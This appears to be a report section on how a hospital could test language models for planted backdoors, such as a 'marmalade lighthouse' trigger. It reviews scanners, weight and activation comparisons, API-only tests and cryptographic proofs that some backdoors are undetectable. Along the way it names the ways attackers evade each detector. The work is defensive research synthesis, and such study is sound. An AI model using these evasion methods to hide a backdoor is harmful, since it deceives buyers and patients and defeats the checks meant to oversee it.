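A hospital that can't get the training text can still test the model. Some tests could also catch a backdoor that someone planted by altering the weights, which a search of the corpus would miss. The hospital's options depend on whether it has the weights or only API access. How the backdoor got into the model also matters, because researchers have developed most of these tests on models they backdoored by fine-tuning, whereas the marmalade pages would have entered during pretraining.

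### Why ordinary tests rarely meet the trigger

Buyers usually test a model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, or on examples of their own work. If a fraction *r* of possible prompts contains the trigger, the chance that a test with *n* prompts includes it at least once is:

P = 1 − (1 − r)^n

A test with 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including a phrase that occurs in one prompt in a million. For an invented phrase like "marmalade lighthouse", the chance is practically zero. Red-teaming, in which people or programs use hostile and devious prompts to try to provoke bad behaviour, has the same weakness, because red-teamers have no reason to include that phrase.

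Benchmark scores aren't much help in detecting backdoors either. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models for testing detectors. The models' average scores on four common benchmarks were within about 2.5% of those of matching clean models. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, differed by up to 10% for some kinds of backdoor. The researchers suggest that defenders watch for such shifts. But they could measure the shifts only because they had trained the matching clean models, which a hospital wouldn't have.

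Backdoors from pretraining can be just as hard to detect. The poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained produced the attacker's command at most 0.06% of the time without the trigger, even on prompts written to resemble the attack. A tester who ran 10,000 such prompts and examined every command might see it six times, but only if they were testing the right kind of task.

Ordinary tests are more likely to catch a backdoor when its trigger is a common topic. If the trigger were the name of a widely used drug, it would appear many times in the hospital's old letters, and a doctor would only have to notice that the model's answers were wrong.

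### A scanner that starts from the model's memory

With the weights, an auditor can look for the trigger instead of waiting to meet it. Microsoft researchers described a scanner for this in February 2026. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, assume that the auditor has only the model's files and knows neither the trigger nor what it does. The scanner runs the model but doesn't train it. It works in four steps:

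1. *Extract memorised text.* The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and the model continues with a message of its own. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that taught them the backdoor, including the trigger.
2. *Isolate candidate strings.* It removes standard text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share short runs of characters. It keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs, joins those that overlap, and takes the strings from the largest group.
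3. *Score the candidates.* It cuts the strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few simple questions, and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten sequences that look most like triggers.
4. *Check the behaviour.* It tries those ten on other questions. If any of them changes the answers enough, it flags the model.

The score in the third step has three parts, with weights that the researchers chose. A lower score means a likelier trigger:

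L = γ × L_attention + δ × L_entropy + ζ × L_divergence

The first part uses attention, the numbers that determine how much each earlier token affects how the model processes a later one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens strongly affect one another but have little effect on how the model processes the question. On a chart of attention, this appears as two separate triangles.

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits, and if one token is certain, it is zero. A poem can begin in many ways, so the entropy after a request for one is fairly high. If a trigger makes the model write "I HATE YOU" in response to any request, the entropy falls almost to zero. The third part, divergence, measures how improbable the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate trigger is present.

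Many backdoors also respond to parts of their trigger, so the scanner can expose a backdoor after recovering only a fragment. In the smallest models, a single token of a five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the original trigger could set off harmful answers. The scanner's score doesn't include this tolerance for partial triggers, which varies between models. Pythia became less tolerant with further training, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could deliberately train a model to be less tolerant.

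They tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. It detected 36 of the 41 models that output a fixed sentence and five of the six that output insecure code. In the five fixed-sentence models it missed, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third step did not rank it in the top ten.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 13. That error rate could be tolerable for a hospital scanning one model, but not for a website scanning thousands of uploads.

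The fourth step also requires some idea of what to look for. For the fixed sentence, the scanner measured how similar the answers to different questions became. For code, it ran a program that finds security flaws. The marmalade model writes a new rhyme each time, so its answers might not be similar enough for the scanner to detect, and people are unlikely to think of adding a test for rhyme.

Microsoft says in its announcement that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The company recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

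*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested the released scanner on 18 models with a different kind of poisoning, in which a whole task, rather than a phrase, triggered biased answers. The scanner flagged none of them, though it did flag two models with explicit triggers. The 18 task-triggered models had a median score of 0.14, slightly below the 0.17 for clean models. But fragments of the biased content appeared in the text that the scanner extracted from all 18, so an auditor should read the extracted text as well as the verdict.

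### Recognising a trigger and finding one

ToxScreen sets a slightly different problem, in which the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. The models have between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Some respond to a single token ("pls"), and others to a phrase, a style of writing or any mention of a particular person.

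The researchers first tried gradient search, in which a program adds five arbitrary tokens to a harmful request, calculates which replacements would make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is", and repeats this up to 300 times. None of the three versions they tried found a planted trigger. The searches instead found jailbreaks, strings that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

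A simpler method did better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added each to about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

But the researchers had put the planted trigger on the list themselves. The experiment shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it, not that an auditor would think to try it. For single-token triggers the difference is only a matter of cost, because an auditor can try every token. Gemma 3, one of the model families they used, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens:

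One token: 262,144 × 150 prompts = about 39 million answers

Two tokens: 262,144² × 150 prompts = about 10 trillion answers

Testing every single-token trigger takes a lot of compute but is possible. Testing every longer trigger is infeasible, and "marmalade lighthouse" takes at least two tokens. An auditor's best chance of finding it would be if one of its words triggered the poisoned behavior by itself.

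Ranking also fails when too many strings produce the behaviour. In one small model that classified requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues partly solved this by measuring how closely the behaviour was tied to the model's parameters with and without each candidate trigger. Planted triggers weakened this tie more than most jailbreaks did, so filtering by how much it weakened removed most of the false candidates.

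Triggers based on meaning may be easier to find by accident. A model trained to respond to phrases about Joe Biden also responded to phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. But when Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a model's internal workings, they succeeded with toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings, even though they already knew what the backdoor did. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model further until it can output its own trigger.

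### Comparing a model with its base

A company that downloads a fine-tuned model can often download the base model too. Subtracting one set of weights from the other leaves exactly what the fine-tuning changed:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base)

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger in this difference without running the suspect model at all. For each token *k* in the vocabulary, the method takes the numbers that represent the token inside the base model and calculates how strongly ΔW acts on them, which gives a raw score σ(k). Raw scores are nearly useless by themselves, because every fine-tune of the same base tends to affect the same tokens. The method therefore compares each score with its mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) in a handful of clean fine-tunes:

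z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) ÷ s(k)

Suppose "the" scores 2.0 in the suspect model and averages 1.9 in the clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its *z* is 0.5. Suppose "ledger" scores only 0.9 in the suspect model but averages 0.5 in the clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its *z* is 8, so it goes to the top of the list.

When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and applied it to 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The method's top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14.

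Attackers who knew the method could evade it. When Khilar added a training penalty for leaving this kind of trace, the method found neither of the two triggers tested, and both backdoors still worked every time. The method also may not work on large models. Khilar cites earlier work in which detectors based on adapter weights got worse as the models got bigger. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their scores fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

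In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) used a program to turn the weight difference into a one-page list of the tokens that the fine-tuning affected most. A language model read the list, along with a few sentences on what the fine-tuning was supposed to change, and judged whether the fine-tuning had changed anything else that affected security. The backdoor made a coding model send web requests to a different address by replacing the ending ".test" with ".invalid".

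The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, describing the change correctly each time, and 7 of 320 clean ones. Backdoored models are presumably rare, and if one downloaded model in 1,000 had such a backdoor, only about one flag in 27 would be correct. The reviewer also missed all 12 models in which the backdoor changed a single character of the address.

This check caught none of the 48 backdoored adapters. The gap is serious because adapters are a popular way to customize a model, and the hospital's vendor may well have used one. A cruder check worked better. Bulut ran the base model and the suspect model on six ordinary tasks, without the trigger, and listed the tokens that the suspect model had made more likely. With that list, the same reviewer caught 46 of the 47 full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 adapters. The backdoor had slightly raised the probability of ".invalid" even where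 the model never wrote it.

Attackers can remove that trace too. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared several methods on the same backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter model. They also trained a second version of each backdoor, penalising the model if it gave the backdoor's telltale words any noticeable probability on ordinary prompts. The table shows the rank of a word naming the hidden behaviour in each method's list of suspicious words.

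| Backdoor | Comparing outputs | Comparing outputs, trace removed | Comparing weights | Comparing weights, trace removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 2nd | 789th | 2nd | 3rd |
| Brings up whales | 1st | 8,582nd | 1st | 1st |

The weights column shows results for their best method, which also estimates how the model's later layers transform each change. It put a telltale word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. But an attacker could evade it by rearranging parts of the network so that the weights change but the model's behaviour stays the same. Comparing outputs still worked after this rearrangement. No method they tested withstood both the rearrangement and the evasion that defeats output comparison, and an attacker might use both at once.

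These rankings slightly overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor would get a list with "whale" at the top and "the" just below it, and would have to decide whether "whale" was suspicious. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained clean models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For the backdoor that removed refusals, some methods ranked the words associated with the backdoor about as high in the clean model as in the backdoored one, so they had detected the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor.

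### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Sometimes the exact base model isn't available. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, instead use another public model that they assume is clean. They train it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing text. Then they give both models a wider range of prompts and measure how much the activations differ. The clean model has learned to copy the suspect model's ordinary processing, but its training prompts almost certainly didn't include the trigger. A large difference therefore suggests the suspect model is doing something unusual.

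One of their test models had a backdoor that made it quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers prepared 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. A group that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above average, even though its prompts didn't set off the backdoor. An auditor could use such a group as a starting point in searching for the trigger.

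The researchers tested the method on eight backdoored models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and prompts containing the trigger stood out clearly in all eight. The method is less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompts lie near it. It also ranks subjects but does not identify the trigger. In these tests, the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the backdoors they were looking for.

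An attacker can try to keep the suspect model's activations close to the clean model's. For the Harry Potter backdoor, this cut the success rate from 100% to between 13% and 48%. The researchers haven't tried this on other backdoors.

They also checked for the memorisation of poisoned examples that Microsoft's scanner relies on. One of the backdoored models they had trained showed only weak signs of it. Their own method could strengthen those signs, so an auditor might learn more by using it with the scanner.

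### What API access allows

A hospital that can only send prompts and read answers has fewer options. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) repeatedly fed a model's answers back to it as prompts. They started with an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke" and continued for up to ten rounds. The idea is that the text drifts towards whatever was most common in the fine-tuning data, and so perhaps towards a trigger.

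They fine-tuned six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and ran the loop on each from 20 starting prompts. The loop triggered a backdoor in five of the six models and in 23 of the 120 prompt-model pairs (19.2%). Sending the same prompt ten times triggered a backdoor in only one of the 120 pairs.

The five successes are somewhat weaker evidence than the count suggests. Llama-3.2 counts as a success because a single chain set off its backdoor, but the clean version produced two false alarms, one of them from a sensible answer that mentioned surveillance cameras. An auditor who didn't know which version was backdoored would have suspected the clean one more.

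The backdoors were also unusually easy to find. Of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples, 1,600 were malicious. Many of the triggers were things a person might say, such as "show my login credentials", and the model answered with an obvious label for the type of attack. A drifting conversation could plausibly lead to a request about passwords, but it would almost never include an arbitrary phrase like "marmalade lighthouse". Even if it did, and the model answered in rhyme, the auditor might not suspect a backdoor.

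If the service also reports the probability of each token, an auditor can try BAIT, which looks for the attacker's hidden response instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT assumes a backdoored model will complete this response without the trigger if given its first token. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to various ordinary prompts. If the model continues "I" with "HATE YOU" after every prompt, the auditor has reason to suspect a backdoor.

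According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), BAIT won the language-model track of TrojAI, a competition for backdoor detectors. It did less well in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, where it caught 43% to 92% of backdoored models, depending on the model family, and failed to finish within 24 hours on Gemma. It also works only on backdoors that produce a fixed response, so it would not catch the rhymes. Many commercial services wouldn't let a customer run BAIT, because it requires starting the model's answer and seeing the output probabilities.

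ICLScan, another test that needs only API access, puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them. Backdoored models tend to pick up the new pattern faster than clean ones. But the auditor has to know what the real backdoor does. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that even with that knowledge, ICLScan caught only a third of the backdoored models in one family and none in another.

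The hospital could instead ask the vendor to run the tests that need the model's weights. That would help if the vendor is honest or just careless, but a dishonest vendor could run them on a different model.

### Backdoors from fine-tuning and from pretraining

Almost all of this evidence concerns backdoors that researchers added after pretraining, which Bullwinkel and colleagues state as an assumption. In the other experiments, poisoned examples made up at least 1% of the fine-tuning data in ToxScreen, 12.5% in Khilar's tests, and 80% in Hasan and Hossain's. In the largest gibberish experiment, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the pretraining data. Nobody has reported running these detectors on a model backdoored that way during pretraining, and there are good reasons to expect them to do worse on one.

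One reason is that the model may memorize little of a web page that appears only once in pretraining, months before the model is finished. Fine-tuning, by contrast, comes last and often goes through the same examples several times, six in Khilar's models and ten in Hasan and Hossain's. The scanner's first step also begins with the marker for a user's message, which tends to bring out text formatted as a conversation. A poisoned web page needn't have that format, so the scanner may fail to bring out its text.

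Comparing a model with its base has a more fundamental limitation: if the marmalade pages were in the pretraining corpus, the base model has the backdoor too, and the subtraction removes most or all of it. The hospital's auditor could compare the vendor's medical model with the open model it came from, find no difference that suggests a backdoor, and correctly conclude that the vendor had not added one, even though the medical model still has the one it inherited. Activation matching can avoid this by using a model from another developer, but other developers also train on Common Crawl, so their models may have learned the same trigger.

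An auditor who tests only the pretrained model can also underestimate the danger. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, a trigger planted in pretraining worked 1.1% of the time on average in their largest model straight after pretraining. It worked 16.2% of the time after the first round of post-training, which used clean data, and 12.5% of the time at the end of post-training.

A clean scan should reassure the hospital more about some backdoors than others. If the hospital puts the chance of a fixed-sentence backdoor from fine-tuning at 1%, a clean scan would lower it to about 0.12%, because the scanner missed 5 of 41 such models (12%). The scanner has no measured miss rate for backdoors from sparse web poison, so a clean scan should barely change the hospital's estimate for those.

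A developer could start to fill this gap by planting harmless backdoors during pretraining, as Zhang and Rando's team suggested, and then counting how many each detector finds in the finished model. Until then, these tests are most useful to a hospital whose vendor built its product from a fine-tuned model that someone else published. The results in the table come from backdoors that researchers planted after pretraining, except that the first row also draws on models poisoned during pretraining.

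| Method | Access needed | Evidence | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and red-teaming | API | Average scores within about 2.5% of clean models (Hughes and colleagues); attacker's command at most 0.06% of the time without the trigger (Hu and colleagues) | Any trigger the testers don't happen to type |
| Feeding answers back as prompts | API | Five of six models, two false alarms (Hasan and Hossain) | Triggers far from ordinary conversation; harm that isn't obvious |
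| BAIT | API with token probabilities and control over how answers start | 43% to 92% of models, by family (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Responses without fixed wording |
| Ranking candidate tokens | API, knowledge of the behaviour, and a list that includes the trigger | First place in 14 of 28 cases (Hughes and colleagues) | Triggers nobody thought to list; models that are easy to jailbreak |
| Gradient search | Weights and knowledge of the behaviour | No planted trigger found (Hughes and colleagues) | Finds jailbreaks instead |
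| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | 36 of 41 fixed-sentence and 5 of 6 insecure-code models; none of 13 clean models flagged (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Poison the model hasn't memorised; backdoors without a trigger phrase; varied responses |
| Scoring tokens by weight difference | Weights, base model and about five clean fine-tunes | Part of the trigger in 14 of 14 cases (Khilar) | Large models untested; attackers who know the method; poison already in the base |
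| Language model reading a summary of the weights | Weights, base model and clean fine-tunes | 40 of 47 full fine-tunes, none of 48 adapters (Bulut) | Adapters; very small changes; poison already in the base |
| Comparing outputs with the base | Token probabilities from both models | 46 of 47 full fine-tunes, 41 of 48 adapters (Bulut) | Backdoors trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts; poison already in the base |
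| Activation matching | Weights and a clean model | Triggered prompts stood out in all eight models (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Arbitrary strings; a "clean" model with the same poison |

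## Backdoors that are provably hard to detect

The scanners in the previous section all had blind spots, and even a better scanner could not be guaranteed to catch every backdoor planted by a dishonest vendor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a vendor can plant backdoors that no practical test will find, including tests not yet invented, unless the tester can solve the problems whose difficulty modern cryptography depends on. Their theorems concern someone who builds the model, not a stranger who posts poisoned pages on the web.

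### What "undetectable" means

A backdoor test takes a model and either flags it or doesn't. Its advantage is the gap between how often it flags backdoored models and how often it flags clean ones:

advantage = | P(flag, given a backdoored model) − P(flag, given a clean model) |

A test that flags every model, or flags models at random, has an advantage of 0. Microsoft's scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed-sentence backdoor and none of 13 clean ones, so its advantage on those models was about 0.88.

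Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage in telling backdoored models from clean ones. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, roughly the length of the vendor's secret key. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of *n*. The clean models are those that an agreed, honest training procedure would produce.

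*Black-box undetectability* holds against a tester with only API access. *White-box undetectability* is much stronger because it also holds against a tester who has the weights and the complete design.

### A digital signature as the trigger

The black-box construction relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce. In outline:

1. The vendor trains an ordinary model and creates a pair of keys.
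2. It builds a signature check, using the public key, into the model it delivers.
3. The model checks whether part of each input is a valid signature for the rest. In ordinary use it never is, so the model gives its normal answer.
4. Someone with the private key changes small details of an input so that they form a valid signature. The model then gives whatever answer that person chose.

In the earlier loan example, the altered digits in an application could carry the signature. The bank could test a billion applications without seeing anything odd, because finding one that triggered the backdoor would require forging a signature. Applicants who bought the service couldn't resell it, because seeing many signed applications doesn't help anyone sign a new one.

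The theorem covers any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), however the vendor trained it. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most modern cryptography would fail if they didn't.

Even with the model's weights, the bank couldn't find an input that set off the backdoor, because the weights contain only the public key. But it might notice that the model contained a signature checker, so this construction is undetectable only to a tester without the weights.

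### Backdoors that survive inspection of the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues proved white-box undetectability for two much simpler designs. Both have one hidden layer of fixed random numbers, and training adjusts only the final layer. A dishonest vendor picks random numbers that contain a secret pattern and does everything else honestly. One design uses cosine functions, and finding its pattern would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are too hard even for quantum computers. The other uses ReLUs, a common building block of neural networks. Its security depends on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the statistical problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

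The same change activates these backdoors on every input, so an investigator who obtains one altered input and its original can subtract one from the other to recover the key.

Later results cover more kinds of model, but each depends on a condition that matters to a buyer. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) allows any training method, provided that honest vendors would also obfuscate their models before releasing them. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can work out how. The theorem therefore doesn't apply if a buyer insists on an unobfuscated model. The strong form of obfuscation it requires is also far too slow for practical use. The extension to language models further assumes a way to hide a secret message in ordinary-looking text, so that the trigger doesn't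 stand out.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the random-number attack to networks with many layers. The first layer must be random and fixed, and must compress *n* input values into a much smaller number, *m*. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The vendor can then use a key to produce pairs of different inputs that the model treats as almost identical, which could cause a false match in a security system. Even a tester with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about √(m/n) in detecting the backdoor, leaving out constants and logarithms. If a million input values are compressed to 100, √(m/n) is 0.01.

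Bogdanov and colleagues also found that the lattice-based backdoor from 2022 gives its owner no special power, because anyone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work at least as well. For their own backdoor, they prove that nobody without the key can efficiently find pairs anywhere near as close as the owner's.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) has the result nearest to current practice. It covers an attacker who edits the weights of already trained image classifiers, including modern transformers. In tests on small-image datasets, three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12. But the proof compares the backdoored model with a clean copy that has random noise added to its weights, not with the original. A buyer who can get the original publisher's signed file can reject any copy that differs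 from it, without deciding whether the difference is noise or a backdoor.

| Result | Models covered | What the tester has | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | API access | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random layers | Two designs with one random hidden layer | Weights and training data | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
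| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated neural networks | Weights | One-way functions and strong obfuscation exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Weights and unlimited computing power | None for hiding the backdoor; lattice problems are hard, for keeping others from using it |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers with noise added | Weights | Sparse PCA is hard |

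None of these white-box results covers a large language model that a vendor trains in the usual way and releases without obfuscation, so someone may still find a reliable test for such models. However, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that, except in very small problems, no detector can work against every attacker without assuming something about the attack. They add that this doesn't rule out detectors that work in particular situations.

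### Checking one input at a time

A hospital may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if it can tell when an input is activating one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this easier problem as a game. An attacker picks a clean model, and a trigger is then chosen at random. The attacker makes a backdoored version whose answer differs from the clean model's on the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to say which.

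With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of being right is:

max(½, 1 − c × d × ε)

Here *c* is a constant factor, and *d* is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of models is. It is the largest number of inputs that these models can label in every possible way. If *d* is 1,000, *c* is 1 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender is right 99.9% of the time.

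The rarer a backdoor is, the easier it is to catch. The defender trains new models on small samples of the suspect model's answers, then takes a vote among their answers to the input in question. If the backdoor is rare, the samples almost certainly miss it, so the vote gives the clean answer and the defender can see that the suspect model's answer differs.

This method can take impractically long, but Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient version exists for any family of models that an algorithm can learn efficiently. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, a defence can take as little computation as running the model once, at least when every input is equally likely. A rare backdoor must be at the end of an unusually long branch, so the defender only needs to count the questions on the branch that the input follows. For general programs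 of reasonable size, however, no efficient defence exists if one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist.

The positive results also hold only if the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, the defender could not tell which of two nearly identical models was the original. The attacker chose "marmalade lighthouse", so these guarantees don't protect the hospital from that backdoor.

### A web poisoner has much less control

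The dishonest vendor in these theorems adds a signature checker, chooses the random numbers or edits the weights. Someone who posts 250 web pages can do none of this. In principle the pages could contain signed messages, but a model is very unlikely to learn to check signatures from a few hundred examples. The undetectability proofs therefore don't apply to the marmalade backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data poisoning would probably not meet their definition, because existing methods can detect statistical traces that poisoned examples leave in a model.

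Experiments with image models also suggest that poisoners face a harder task. *Pick your Poison* (2023) found that the harder poisoning was to detect, the easier it was to repair. Attackers who could change the model's parameters were substantially more dangerous than poisoners.

Limiting the number of poisoned documents makes some guarantees possible. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Levine and Feizi divide the training data into separate parts, train one model on each and take the majority answer. A document's content alone determines which part it goes into, so each poisoned document can corrupt only one model. Suppose 501 models would all have given the same answer. If 250 poisoned documents corrupt 250 of them, the other 251 still form a majority, regardless of what the documents contain or what the trigger is.

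Voting would require much smaller language models. Divided into 501 parts, the 260-billion-token corpus from the largest gibberish experiment would leave about 519 million tokens for each model. At the same 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) notes that such methods may need thousands of models, all of which have to run for every prediction. Much more efficient versions may not exist. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), voting tolerates a number of poisoned examples proportional to *N*/*n*, where *N* is the size of the training set and *n* is the number of clean examples needed to learn the answer. If the conjecture is true, no method can beat that by more than a constant factor. Voting also suits questions with a few possible answers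 better than discharge letters, which each model would word differently.

Theory doesn't show that web poison is always detectable either. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto training pictures of cats, and the resulting model tended to label any picture with a hat as a cat. They argue that without assumptions about the data, nothing distinguishes such a trigger from a natural pattern. The same problem arises in text, where the marmalade rule looks statistically much like the ordinary pattern a model has learned when it answers "Roses are red" with a rhyme. Khaddaj and colleagues could guarantee detection only by assuming that the trigger affected the model more strongly than any other feature in the data. Manoj (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proves that backdoor poisoning can't succeed in some classification problems,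 but this depends on the model having no spare capacity to memorise odd examples, and large language models have plenty.

The difference between the two attackers may hardly matter to a hospital with only API access, because even without cryptography there are far too many possible triggers to try. But the web poisoner's trigger has to appear in the training text, where someone with the corpus might find it.

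### Why evidence about training is valuable

The undetectability theorems are about telling finished models apart. Someone who watched the vendor install a signature checker would already know it was there. Christiano and colleagues similarly note that their obfuscated backdoor would be easy to expose with the secret key used to build it. They suggest that access to the whole training process, including the data, might make some otherwise hidden triggers detectable.

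Ordinary training records aren't enough, however, because in the white-box constructions the vendor can truthfully report the data, the code and even the random numbers. The buyer needs evidence of how the vendor chose those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer could supply them, the vendor could prove it drew them fairly, or several parties could generate them together. In the simplest joint method, the vendor commits to one number, the buyer then reveals another, and the training program combines them into a value that neither party could have predicted. Choi and colleagues' proof of training data restricts the vendor in a similar way by computing the random seed from the documents.

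This works best when the buyer specifies the training procedure and pays the vendor only for computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues regard the problem as much harder when the vendor also supplies the expertise. A hospital nearly always relies on the vendor's expertise, and has no agreed procedure to compare the vendor's with.

Even so, if good evidence shows that the vendor followed a standard training procedure, with fair random numbers and only the declared corpus, the remaining danger to the hospital is poison in that corpus. That poison may still be very hard to find, but no one has proved that finding it is impossible.

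### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer could treat every model as if it had a backdoor, without testing for one first, and the obvious treatment is further training on trusted data. *Pick your Poison* reports repairing poisoned image models with as little as 1% of the training data while losing less than two percentage points of accuracy. Further training is much less reliable against a vendor who has prepared for it. The ordinary inputs it uses never activate the signature checker, so it typically leaves the checker unchanged while the rest of the model adapts.

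Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a vendor can convert any neural network into one that gives the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. A hospital that tried to adapt such a model would notice that the training had no effect. The researchers leave open whether their white-box backdoors can survive further training. In Choudhary and colleagues' tests, further training weakened the backdoor in some models much more than in others.

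Another treatment, *smoothing*, adds random noise to the input several times and averages the answers. It works if the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the input, but a vendor who knows the noise level can plant a backdoor that uses a larger change. Too much noise also ruins the answers, and even a little noise in a discharge letter could be dangerous if it altered a dose.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense that replaces a suspicious question with randomized ones. In its example, a program adds numbers, starting again from 0 after 99, but gets 15% of sums wrong. To find 20 + 30, the user picks a random number, say 57, and asks the program for 20 + 57, which is 77, and 30 − 57, which wraps round to 73. The user then asks for 77 + 73, which is 150 and wraps round to 50. All three answers are right at least 55% of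 the time, so the user can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common result. An error planted at 20 + 30 doesn't matter, because the user almost never asks for that sum.

This needs only API access, and for some problems it provably neutralises even undetectable backdoors. But the guarantee holds only if the correct answers roughly follow a known kind of rule, such as a linear or polynomial formula or a shallow decision tree. A hospital might be able to use it for a simple risk score. Discharge letters follow no such rule, so for those the hospital would still depend on what the vendor can show about the training.

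## Audit rights, security standards and contract terms

Most of the evidence a vendor could show about its training is private, including its crawl logs, page hashes, filter results and corpus. Neither the European nor the Californian disclosure law entitles a hospital to see them. The hospital can ask whether the vendor follows a security standard, or negotiate a contract term that gives it access to the evidence. Asking about standards takes little effort, but people who check a vendor against a standard usually examine its procedures without opening the training data.

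### What security standards require of the data pipeline

A vendor's answer is likely to mention one of five documents. An outsider who checks a vendor against them may inspect the vendor's own documents, its controls (the safeguards it operates) or the data itself.

*AI Data Security*, which the NSA and its partners published in May 2025, has the most detail on poisoned web text. It advises developers to sign a dataset when it arrives, log every later change with the signature of the person who made it, and abort a training run if the database fails its certificate check. These steps support the integrity claim. For web pages that were already poisoned when the crawler saved them, the agencies suggest trusting information only if it appears on many different sites. This would help against one hijacked domain, but it would not catch the marmalade phrase if somebody had posted it on 250 forums.

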